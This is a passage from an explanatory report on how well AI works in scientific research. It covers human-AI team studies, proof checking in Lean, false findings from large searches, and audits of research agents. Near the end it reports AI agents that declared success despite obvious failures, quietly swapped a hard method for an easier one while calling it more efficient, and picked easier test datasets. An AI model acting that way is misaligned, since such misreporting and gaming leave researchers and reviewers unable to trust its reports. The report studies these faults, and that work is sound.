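The relevant comparison depends on the choice being made. If the law requires a doctor to make the final diagnosis, a hospital mainly needs to know whether the AI improves the doctor's decisions. A laboratory choosing between an AI alone and an AI working with an expert needs to know whether the expert would improve the results.

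### What hundreds of comparisons show

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put the effects on one scale, they divided each difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores on a test usually vary by about 10 points around the average, an effect of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

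On this scale, teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two partners working alone. On average, the AI helped people, but letting the stronger partner work alone would have produced better results.

Teams fell short of the better partner by 0.27 when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, but came out ahead by 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effects came from creative tasks, too few to rule out an average gain of zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative tasks a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, both partners made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

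Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When the person was better, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, and people who are good at a task are probably also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who judged hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time, so they had little basis for overruling a program that was right 73% of the time. This is awkward for scientific discovery, because experts often turn to AI for the parts of the work they cannot do well themselves.

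The experiments in that review mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Almost none of those papers were in the earlier review. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. This is the same pattern as before, though some of the numbers may be wrong because the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

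Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came with a measurement of how the AI performed alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the people added anything. It also measures only immediate performance, so it cannot show whether people who rely on AI lose skill over time.

Teams in the update tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This correlation may not be causal, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. AlphaEvolve, Robin and Anthropic's biology agents all divide the work this way, so averages from experiments in which a person accepts or rejects an AI's answer may not apply to them.

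Individual studies also depart from the average in both directions. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses 8,723 judgements by clinicians in six settings. In every setting, clinicians did better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. The same paper cites a coding benchmark on which an AI agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who used a language model to help decide how much stock to order did about 10% better than people alone or the model alone, whichever did better.

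### How a weaker partner can help

A person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve the result if the two make different mistakes and both tend to be less confident when they are wrong. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 171 neuroscience experts. They saw two versions of a published study's summary, one with altered results, and had to pick the original and rate their confidence. Three Llama 2 language models did the same task and were more accurate on average, but combining the experts' judgments with the models' still improved accuracy.

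The experts and the models worked separately, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards with a formula that multiplies each one's confidence by a weight learned from other cases. Suppose the model has a weight of 2 and chooses version A with a confidence of 0.2, while the expert has a weight of 1 and chooses version B with a confidence of 0.9. Version A gets 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and version B gets 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the combined answer is B. If the model's confidence had been 0.6, A would have won with 1.2, so the expert can overrule the more heavily weighted model only when the model's confidence is low.

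Adding the human answers improved every combination of models. But when the researchers ignored confidence and used only the weights, teams with a person no longer reliably did better than the models alone.

Llama 2 is now a very old model, and Yáñez and colleagues avoided the most accurate models available at the time because people may have nothing to add to a far better model. Their result shows that experts can improve the predictions of a model more accurate than they are, but not that they would still improve the predictions of today's models.

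### Experiments with researchers at work

So far, experiments on research tasks have found clearer benefits from adding people to an AI than from adding AI to people.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce the results of published social science papers and find errors in their code. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with only minimal guidance. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results and teams with an assistant 91%, so the assistant made no clear difference. Teams led by ChatGPT had a success rate 57 percentage points lower than teams without AI, according to an earlier conference summary, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025).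 That gap is probably out of date, because AI agents have since become much better at running and repairing code.

A newer experiment still found a large benefit from human involvement. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out complete social science studies, from choosing a question to writing the paper. The agents worked without people in 100 runs, while in another 100 a person had to approve the research question, the method for separating cause from correlation, and the decision to publish. Expert reviewers found critical failures in 72% of the runs without people and 16% of the runs with human approval. The difference was largest for a population register from Qing-dynasty China, the least familiar of the four datasets, where the rates were 88% and 16%.

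The runs with human approval also used fixed programs to prepare the data and do the statistics, whereas in the other runs the language model wrote its own code. A further 80 runs suggested that human approval and the fixed programs both helped. Even so, reviewers rejected the causal reasoning in 35% of the runs with human approval. No economists did the same studies without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the team did better than a person alone would have.

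*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI is a better partner than another person. Thirty-five student teams wrote 70 one-page research proposals, about half with AI and half with only human partners. Human reviewers rated the two groups about equally, and revising a proposal improved it more than having an AI partner did. But the language model GPT-4.1 gave higher ratings to the proposals written with AI, which is a reason for caution about systems such as Co-Scientist, in which a language model judges the hypotheses. The comparison is rough, though, because the two groups worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, so one group may have had easier questions.

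Working together also has drawbacks, such as the time people spend explaining things to each other. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) studied this in 1,482 sessions on data analysis tasks, with AI models playing the human members of the team. Adding members sometimes made the results worse. Teams did better when they had a shared memory and a particular member had to approve certain actions. Real people might behave differently, but they would also need to coordinate.

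An agent may not ask for help even when it can. In *Position*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on the small model GPT-5-mini a tool for questioning its user, and it asked one question across ten research tasks. When they told it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and its average score fell from 0.36 to 0.24. An automatic message answered each question by telling the agent to carry on, so the experiment measured the harm from interruptions without the benefit of an expert's answers.

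In an example from the same paper, a theorist worked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a theorem they had never found time to write up. Over eight prompts, the model planned the paper, drafted it and filled in the proofs, while the theorist pointed out missing earlier work and corrected a false assumption. Emami and colleagues call this synergy, but nobody measured what the theorist or the model would have produced alone.

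### Ideas before and after someone tries them

When AI proposes ideas, the value of its partnership with experts depends partly on how good those ideas are. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a trial with more than 100 language-processing researchers, found that reviewers who did not know the source rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than experts' ideas but slightly less feasible.

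The same Stanford group then tested what happened when people carried the ideas out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly gave each of 43 researchers one idea, without saying where it came from. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had generated the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could adjust the details of the experiments but not the central method. Other experts, who also did not know the source of the ideas, then reviewed the papers. These are the average scores, out of 10.

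| | Expert ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead on every measure. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas, but with only 43 projects, the experts' final lead could be due to chance. Researchers spent less time on the AI's ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the experts' ideas, although reviewers rated the code equally good and equally faithful to the original idea.

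The trial showed more clearly that reviewers' scores before the work began were mostly poor predictors of the scores afterwards. Experts who choose among ideas before they are tried may therefore often choose badly, whether the ideas come from people or from AI. That weakens the case for having an AI generate a long list and a person pick from it, unless some quick test can help with the choice.

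The models in these trials are now old, but ideas may still be a weak point for AI. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 71% of the gap in quality between AI-generated and human papers to the quality of the ideas, and the rest to how well the research was carried out.

### Seventy-three researchers and 25 language models

The most detailed comparison of scientific reasoning in people and AI comes from the social sciences. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to 13 professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models. The study did not test people and AI working together.

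Participants predicted which features of an academic paper make it more or less likely to discuss racial inequality, and then did the same for gender inequality. There were 13 features, including the paper's field and the estimated share of women among its authors. The researchers created an answer key by using machine learning on about 80,000 papers for race and 95,000 for gender. For each topic, they kept the five features that predicted best on their own (main effects) and the three best of the 78 possible pairs (interactions). In an interaction, the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, having more female authors might matter in social science journals but not elsewhere.

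Before seeing the key, each participant chose five features and three pairs, predicted whether each would make the subject more or less common, and wrote a theory to explain the choices. A correct choice with the right direction earned 1 point, a correct choice with the wrong direction lost 1, and any other choice earned nothing. The score was the total divided by the number of choices. Someone who chose four correct features but got the direction of one wrong would score (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. Random guessing would average 0.

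The researchers also averaged the people's predictions and, separately, the models' predictions, and scored each average as if it came from one participant.

| Task | Average person | Average model | Crowd of people | Crowd of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, main effects | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, main effects | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, interactions | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
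| Gender, interactions | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

Individually, the models did as well as people or better. Their large advantage was on interactions for race, where they scored about three times as high. On interactions for gender, neither group did better than guessing, although the 17 people who had published on inequality averaged 0.118. Expertise may help with the hardest questions, but this is only one result among many.

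The crowd of people did significantly better than the crowd of models on main effects for race. The other differences between the crowds, including the models' lead on interactions for race, could be due to chance.

A crowd can score higher than its members because their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose the correct features are numbers 1 to 5. One person picks 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, and another picks 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9. Both give the right direction for their three correct features, so each scores 0.6. In the average of their predictions, feature 3 has full weight and the other eight have half. The crowd's score, which measures how closely these weights match the key, is 0.77. If both people had made the same choices, the average would still score 0.6.

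The people's predictions were on average 86% more varied than the models', so they gained more from averaging. People kept their advantage on main effects when the researchers compared crowds of equal size, so the larger number of people does not explain it. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that most people make. For example, only 18 of the 98 participants chose the share of female authors, although it was one of the best predictors of whether a paper discussed racial inequality.

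The models also wrote more elaborate theories. Their explanations were more than twice as long as the people's, and their cause-and-effect diagrams contained about five hidden factors instead of two. Human and AI reviewers who did not know the source preferred the models' theories. But participants with more complex theories did not make more accurate predictions, so a scientist who picks the theory that looks most thorough could easily pick the wrong one.

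People and models could revise their theories after seeing the answer key. The models changed theirs 42% more than people did, but they changed good theories about as much as bad ones. People made larger changes when their predictions had been further off. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have written a new theory to suit the longer prompt instead of correcting the old one.

These results all come from one subject, with a fixed list of features and a format that may suit language models. The answer key also contains correlations, so a theory could predict it well and still be wrong about the causes. Li and colleagues propose, but did not test, that several people and one strong model might make the best team, which would keep most of the human variety and add the model's strength with interactions.

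### An AI that avoids the experts

If a partner is most useful when it approaches a problem differently, researchers could build an AI to search where people are not looking. Sourati and Evans (2023) did this in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* by including the scientists themselves in the data.

The program builds a network that links each paper's authors to the materials and properties it mentions, then takes many random walks through it. If walks that start from a property, such as the ability to turn heat into electricity, often reach a certain material, there are probably scientists who know about both and could make the connection. A simple measure of this is the share of authors on either subject who have written about both. If 100 scientists have written about the property, 50 about the material and 10 about both, there are 140 scientists altogether,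 and the share is 10/140, or about 7%.

The researchers tested the program by giving it only papers from before 2001 and checking its predictions against discoveries made through 2018. For materials and new uses of existing drugs, it predicted discoveries up to 400% better than models that used only the papers' content. Materials with a larger share of common authors also tended to be discovered sooner, so the program was partly predicting where scientists would look.

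The researchers then reversed the preference, so that the program looked for promising connections that few scientists could notice because almost nobody knew both subjects. Arrowsmith had instead looked for groups of articles that almost nobody cited together. As the new program moved further from the experts, fewer of its suggestions matched later discoveries, as expected. Their scientific promise fell more slowly, so up to a point the program found ideas that looked sound but that people were unlikely to reach soon. For drugs, however, "promise" meant a theoretical score based on the proteins involved, and laboratory tests would have to show whether the ideas were any good.

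### Whole fields can narrow

A tool can help every scientist who uses it and still make science as a whole less varied. A 2026 study in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao, Evans and colleagues looked for this effect across published research. According to a summary by Emami and colleagues, research done with AI produced three times as many papers but covered a 5% narrower range of topics.

One plausible reason is that AI works best where data are already plentiful. Scientists who move to such topics may publish more, but if many do so, fewer will study other topics. The 25 language models produced similar theories, which suggests another reason. Scientists who ask similar models for ideas may get similar answers.

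The threefold difference in output does not mean AI would triple anyone's productivity. The study was not an experiment, and scientists who use AI may have been more productive or better funded to begin with. The narrowing is small by comparison, but an individual scientist could not notice it.

### The materials laboratory study

A large randomised trial in a working laboratory would give much better evidence, and for a few months one seemed to exist. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described more than 1,000 scientists at a company's materials laboratory, which had supposedly introduced an AI tool to its teams in random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, and that the best scientists benefited most because they were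 better at choosing among the AI's suggestions.

In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave no details, citing student privacy.

If nobody can rely on the data, the paper provides no evidence for the 44%, even as a rough estimate, or for its finding about the best scientists, however plausible that finding sounds. Articles and reports from before May 2025 that rely on the paper have the same problem. A small sample or a doubtful interpretation would be less serious, because the study could still provide some evidence.

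## How can people check a result they could not have found?

People can often check a result they could never have found. It takes a while to find two numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is 8,051. The same is true in research. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen describes an AI proof that starts where Yuen's own paper on the problem stopped. The proof overcomes the limits of Yuen's strategy with techniques from other fields, yet Yuen thought checking all the calculations might take only an afternoon.

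Other claims have no such quick check. The obvious way to confirm that 8,053 is prime is to divide it by all 24 primes below 90. An example can prove that something exists, but not that something doesn't exist or that a rule holds in every case. Any computer can confirm that AlphaEvolve's 593 balls in eleven dimensions do not overlap, for example, but that doesn't show whether 594 would fit.

The right check depends on the claim. A proof can guarantee that a theorem is true. New data can show whether a pattern was a coincidence, and an experiment can help distinguish a cause from a mere correlation. To find out whether a result is new, someone has to search the literature.

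### Reading a proof

Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them. In First Proof, a challenge that tests AI on unpublished research problems, experts check the answers in the same way. In February 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at all ten problems in the first batch. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five were probably correct, but that experts rejected one the company had been confident about. For a second batch, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard University to grade the answers of four AI systems. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that answers to seven of the ten problems passed.

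AI now produces far more proofs than people can read this carefully. OpenAI released 722 papers in early October 2026. Grading them all with three mathematicians per problem would take more than 2,000 people. Three of the papers have already been retracted because of a sign error.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker is a program that checks every step of a proof against the basic rules of logic, so people don't have to check the steps themselves. The theorem and its proof must first be translated into a formal language, which until recently people had to do by hand. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that the formal version took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of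 Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

In Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians, people and AI systems can propose any steps, but a theorem counts as proved only if a central program called the kernel accepts them all. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. The mathematician Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs, so a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

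Somebody still has to run the check, and checking a very long proof takes a powerful computer. Anthropic asked a mathematician who writes for the Lean blog Xena to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The check ran out of memory on the mathematician's own machine and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel can also contain mistakes. According to the Collatz conjecture, if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1, you always reach 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI assistance, that Lean accepted because its kernel lacked a necessary check. The independent checker nanoda accepted it too, because the version Kumar used had a different mistake. Lean's creator writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that another user reduced the disproof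 to a few lines that exposed the bug, and that the Lean team had a fix ready an hour after the report.

People disagree about how much a second checker helps. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof depended on two unrelated mistakes, one of which nanoda's developers had already fixed in a newer version. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel's checking method never accepts a contradiction, provided that standard set theory contains none. A current Lean proof is therefore unlikely to be wrong because of a kernel error, especially if several kernels accept it. A mistake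 in the statement of the theorem is more likely.

### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the theorem they had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says roughly that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. If you write this in Lean for all natural numbers, the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement, but people would soon notice the mistake because nobody could prove the statement.

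A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. In *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, Naskrecki gives the example "if *p* is prime and *p* equals 4, then *p* is odd". No prime equals 4, so the statement applies to no numbers and Lean accepts a proof of it. At a glance, a reader might mistake it for the theorem that every prime above 2 is odd.

Spotting such mistakes can take a lot of reading. Lean's shared library, mathlib, contains more than 100,000 definitions that people have checked, but newer mathematics often needs definitions it lacks. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib.

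About 45% of the papers in OpenAI's early October release came with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, the main result of one paper is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code proves only Corollary 5.4. According to the notes accompanying the *OpenAI Math Collection*, some results without formal proofs "could have issues". By mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the formal and written statements for many of the other papers with code, although the Xena post reports no reason to expect problems.

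A tool called Comparator can do part of this work. It takes one file with the statement to be proved and another with the AI's proof. According to Lean Reservoir, a successful check guarantees that the proof is of exactly that statement, that it uses only approved axioms (assumptions accepted without proof), and that Lean's kernel accepts it. Without the check on axioms, an AI could "prove" a theorem by assuming it. People then need to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, not the proof, which may run to millions of lines.

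The written proof needs a separate check, even when the formal statement is right. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, a flow driven by an outside force can "blow up", meaning that some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof does not follow the written argument. This can easily happen, because an AI trying to satisfy Lean may replace a vague or faulty step with a different one that works. The formal proof still establishes its own statement, but it is not evidence that the written argument is sound, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from that argument or reuse it.

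Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing correctly in every case. The proof concerns the hardest imaginable texts, so it doesn't show that AI will usually get ordinary papers wrong. Their examples of actual mistranslations are better evidence of a practical problem.

### The Yang–Mills review

Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's next release, in late October, included results in physics as well as mathematics. One was a proof, checked in Lean, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. Physicists use this theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together.

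A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof before publication. According to their statements, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they spent their time comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the written version. They regarded the validity of the formal proof as something "which a computer settles".

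The comparison showed that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. Lean could not have detected this, because the weaker theorem was true and its proof valid. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The result therefore stands, but establishing it took both a computer and five specialists.

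The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction depends on. No proof checker can detect this, because missing references don't make a proof invalid. But readers need the references to see which part is new, and the people who did the earlier work deserve credit.

Some scientists objected that the committee had kept the proof to itself during the review. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because the material can then appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they accept that a group should not set such a policy for itself. On 25 November they released all the other material OpenAI had given them, marked it as unassessed, and suggested that a professional society lead a discussion of the rules.

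### Errors in the longest proof

Proof checkers can also expose mistakes in results that people have trusted for decades. One long-trusted result is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists every such group. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the pieces that make up all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

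In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a complete Lean version of the proof that classifies the finite simple groups. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Most of the problems they found in the published work were small, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions. Thirty-four departures from the published record were more noteworthy, and the most serious involved a major step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. The new version proves the theorem another way, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

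A proof accepted by Lean establishes the intended theorem only if the definitions in the formal statement are right. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the groups on the list, including 26 exceptional ones that belong to no family. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those 26 definitions carefully, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. If the code defined one of these groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Lean would not have accepted a proof of it. The proof is therefore good evidence that the definitions leave nothing out, but weaker evidence that they don't let too much in, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

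### Why large searches produce false findings

Scientists who look for patterns in data have no check as strong as Lean. They usually begin with a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong as the one they found. With the common threshold of 5%, about one in 20 false hypotheses passes by luck. That risk is tolerable for a single hypothesis, but the baker's notes cover twenty conditions, which form 1,140 possible triples. If her nephew tested every triple and none of them mattered, about 57 would still pass.

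An AI can test thousands of hypotheses. Suppose it tests 10,000, of which 100 are true, and each test detects a true relationship 80% of the time (80% power). It then finds 80 true relationships, but 5% of the 9,900 false hypotheses, or 495, also pass. All 575 findings are "statistically significant", but 86% of them are false.

The best remedy is to test the findings again on new data.

| | True | False | Share of findings that are false |
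|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses at the start | 100 | 9,900 | |
| Passed one test | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| Passed an independent repeat | 64 | about 25 | 28% |
| Passed a second repeat | about 51 | about 1 | 2% |

Each repeat removes most of the false findings, but also a fifth of the true ones. The repeats must also be independent. If an AI analyses the same data again in a slightly different way, it will probably find the same coincidences. New data do not help either if they share a fault with the old data, for example because both came from a thermometer that always reads too high.

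Another remedy is to choose better hypotheses. If half of the 10,000 hypotheses were true, only 6% of the findings from the first test would be false. Domain experts who rule out implausible hypotheses in advance therefore make every later test more reliable, provided they don't also rule out the true ones.

### AutoDiscovery's search for surprises

AutoDiscovery, an AI agent from the research institute Ai2, can search a dataset without being given a precise question. It proposes and tests hypotheses, then ranks the results by Bayesian surprise, which Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes as the gap between the model's prediction and the data. If the model assigns a 90% probability to the hypothesis that heat shortens a battery's life, and the data suggest that it doesn't, the surprise is large. If the data agree with the prediction,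 the surprise is small, so widely expected results rank near the bottom.

However, mistakes are often surprising too. If the model's predictions are sensible, most hypotheses that contradict them are false, like the 9,900 in the calculation. A result at the top of the list is therefore more likely than an ordinary one to come from coincidence or a fault in the data, so it needs more careful checking.

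In spring 2026, ten student teams at the University of Washington spent several weeks checking AutoDiscovery's output. One team found a hint that the diagnostic tests used to measure a battery's health may wear it out. The evidence was only a correlation, and the laboratory may have tested some batteries more often because they were already ageing badly.

Another team had data from six million simulations of polymers, which are long chain-like molecules. Chemists have two standard ways of estimating an atom's electric charge, and for decades they had expected the two to disagree most on atoms that attract electrons strongly, such as oxygen. AutoDiscovery found an apparent exception in the polymer data. The students traced the rule back to the paper that first documented it and found no published explanation of why polymers would differ.

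A third team was inserting a light-sensitive segment into proteins so that light would switch them on. AutoDiscovery suggested that the insertions worked when a few strong contacts held the segment in place, rather than many weak ones. This agreed with every design the team had tested in the laboratory and with a long-established principle of how proteins bind, which makes the pattern more believable but also less new.

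The fourth team got almost nothing useful from running AutoDiscovery on 24,000 simulated arrangements of a nuclear reactor. About half of the hypotheses were illogical, and none was worth pursuing. The students concluded that simulated data didn't suit a system that measures surprise against what happens in the real world. With measurements from real reactor experiments, AutoDiscovery produced about 15 leads that seemed worth a closer look.

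Ai2 chose which four projects to describe and does not report how many leads survived across all ten, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. In these examples, the students needed to know chemistry, physics and the older literature to sort the leads. The battery question also needs a new experiment.

### An audit of Kosmos

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, works on a larger scale. A scientist supplies a dataset and a goal, and Kosmos's AI agents analyse the data, read papers and propose hypotheses for up to 12 hours. In an average run, the agents read 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code, so nobody could retrace all of their work. But people can check the final reports one statement at a time, because each statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

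In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked outside scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists had to do their own analysis or find their own support in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine the two | 57.9% |
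| All statements | 79.4% |

Kosmos did worst at interpretation, where 57.9% of its statements were accurate. That figure is rough, because the percentages imply that only 19 of the statements were interpretations, 11 of them accurate. A false interpretation can do the most harm because readers tend to remember the conclusion. The company that makes Kosmos chose the three reports and ran the assessment.

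Conclusions usually depend on several statements. With an accuracy of 79.4% per statement, if an argument needs three and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are right is 0.794³, or about 50%.

One of Kosmos's projects shows how an interpretation can go beyond correct data. Researchers had cooled mice in a way that protected their brains from injury, then measured the chemicals in them. Kosmos analysed the same data without access to the researchers' conclusions, and also found that the main change was in the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Its figures matched theirs almost exactly. Kosmos concluded that the brain was recycling these building blocks rather than making more from scratch. But the data covered only the amounts present at one moment. Those amounts don't show how fast the building blocks were being made or recycled, so Kosmos could not determine from them where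 the building blocks came from.

### When only an experiment can decide

To find out whether diagnostic tests damage batteries, someone would have to take similar batteries, randomly choose which to test often, and compare them months later. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in biomedicine, where tests are slow, costly and only partly informative. It contrasts these tests with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check each candidate at almost no cost as soon as an AI generates it.

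The cost limits how many findings anyone can check. The HALO team estimated that testing one compound costs about $2,500. At that price, testing all 575 findings from the earlier calculation would cost about $1.4 million, most of it spent on the 495 false ones. The delay also matters, because an AI that waits weeks for each result has few chances to learn from its mistakes, whereas AlphaEvolve gets a score for every program it tries.

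An experiment is only partly informative when several explanations predict the same result, as happened with one of the yeast genes studied by the robot scientist Adam. Suppose 10 of 100 hypotheses are true, and an experiment gives the predicted result for 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. It would succeed for 8 true hypotheses and 18 false ones, so a success raises the chance that a hypothesis is true from 10% to only 31%. A second success, in an equally informative experiment with different weaknesses, would raise it to 64%.

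### Has somebody already found it?

A correct result may not be new. Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades, but it had found them in papers that other people had already published. Bloom explained that "open" on his list meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and the executive deleted the announcement.

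GPT-5's search was still useful, since specialists had overlooked those papers. AI can also do much more than search for old answers. The *OpenAI Math Collection* of October 2026 includes new papers on several of Erdős's questions, such as the reciprocal-sum conjecture and the problem of distinct distances in higher dimensions.

One earlier paper is enough to refute a claim that a result is new, but no search can fully confirm the claim. Someone may have found the result earlier and described it in different terms or, as in the dispute over ART, not yet published it. Asking the people who know the problem best helps, as the Yang–Mills committee's complaint about credit shows.

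A result may also have been in a language model's training data. Mitchener and colleagues report that Kosmos reproduced three findings without opening the papers that contained them. In two cases the papers were unpublished or came out too late for the underlying models to have learned from them. The third finding was already published, so a model may have reproduced it from its training data.

### Faults that a finished paper hides

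Most readers see only the paper at the end of a project, and a well-written paper can describe bad research. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents attempt four machine-learning projects from the idea to the finished paper. Three failed. The agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failures, and often replaced a difficult method with an easier one. In one project, the training program hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, so the agent switched to a simpler method and described it as more efficient. The fourth project produced a paper that passed review by people and AI, but only after people had toned down its claims. The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones are much better at long tasks. But a reader would still need more than the paper to notice that an agent had switched to an easier method.

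In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four faults in two systems that write machine-learning papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the systems could not rely on remembered answers. A program had to learn a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

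The first possible fault was choosing easy tests. The researchers offered the systems 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and asked them to pick four. The datasets had meaningless names, and each came with the best score that an existing method had supposedly achieved. The systems tended to pick datasets with high scores, which were the easier ones, or the first few on the list.

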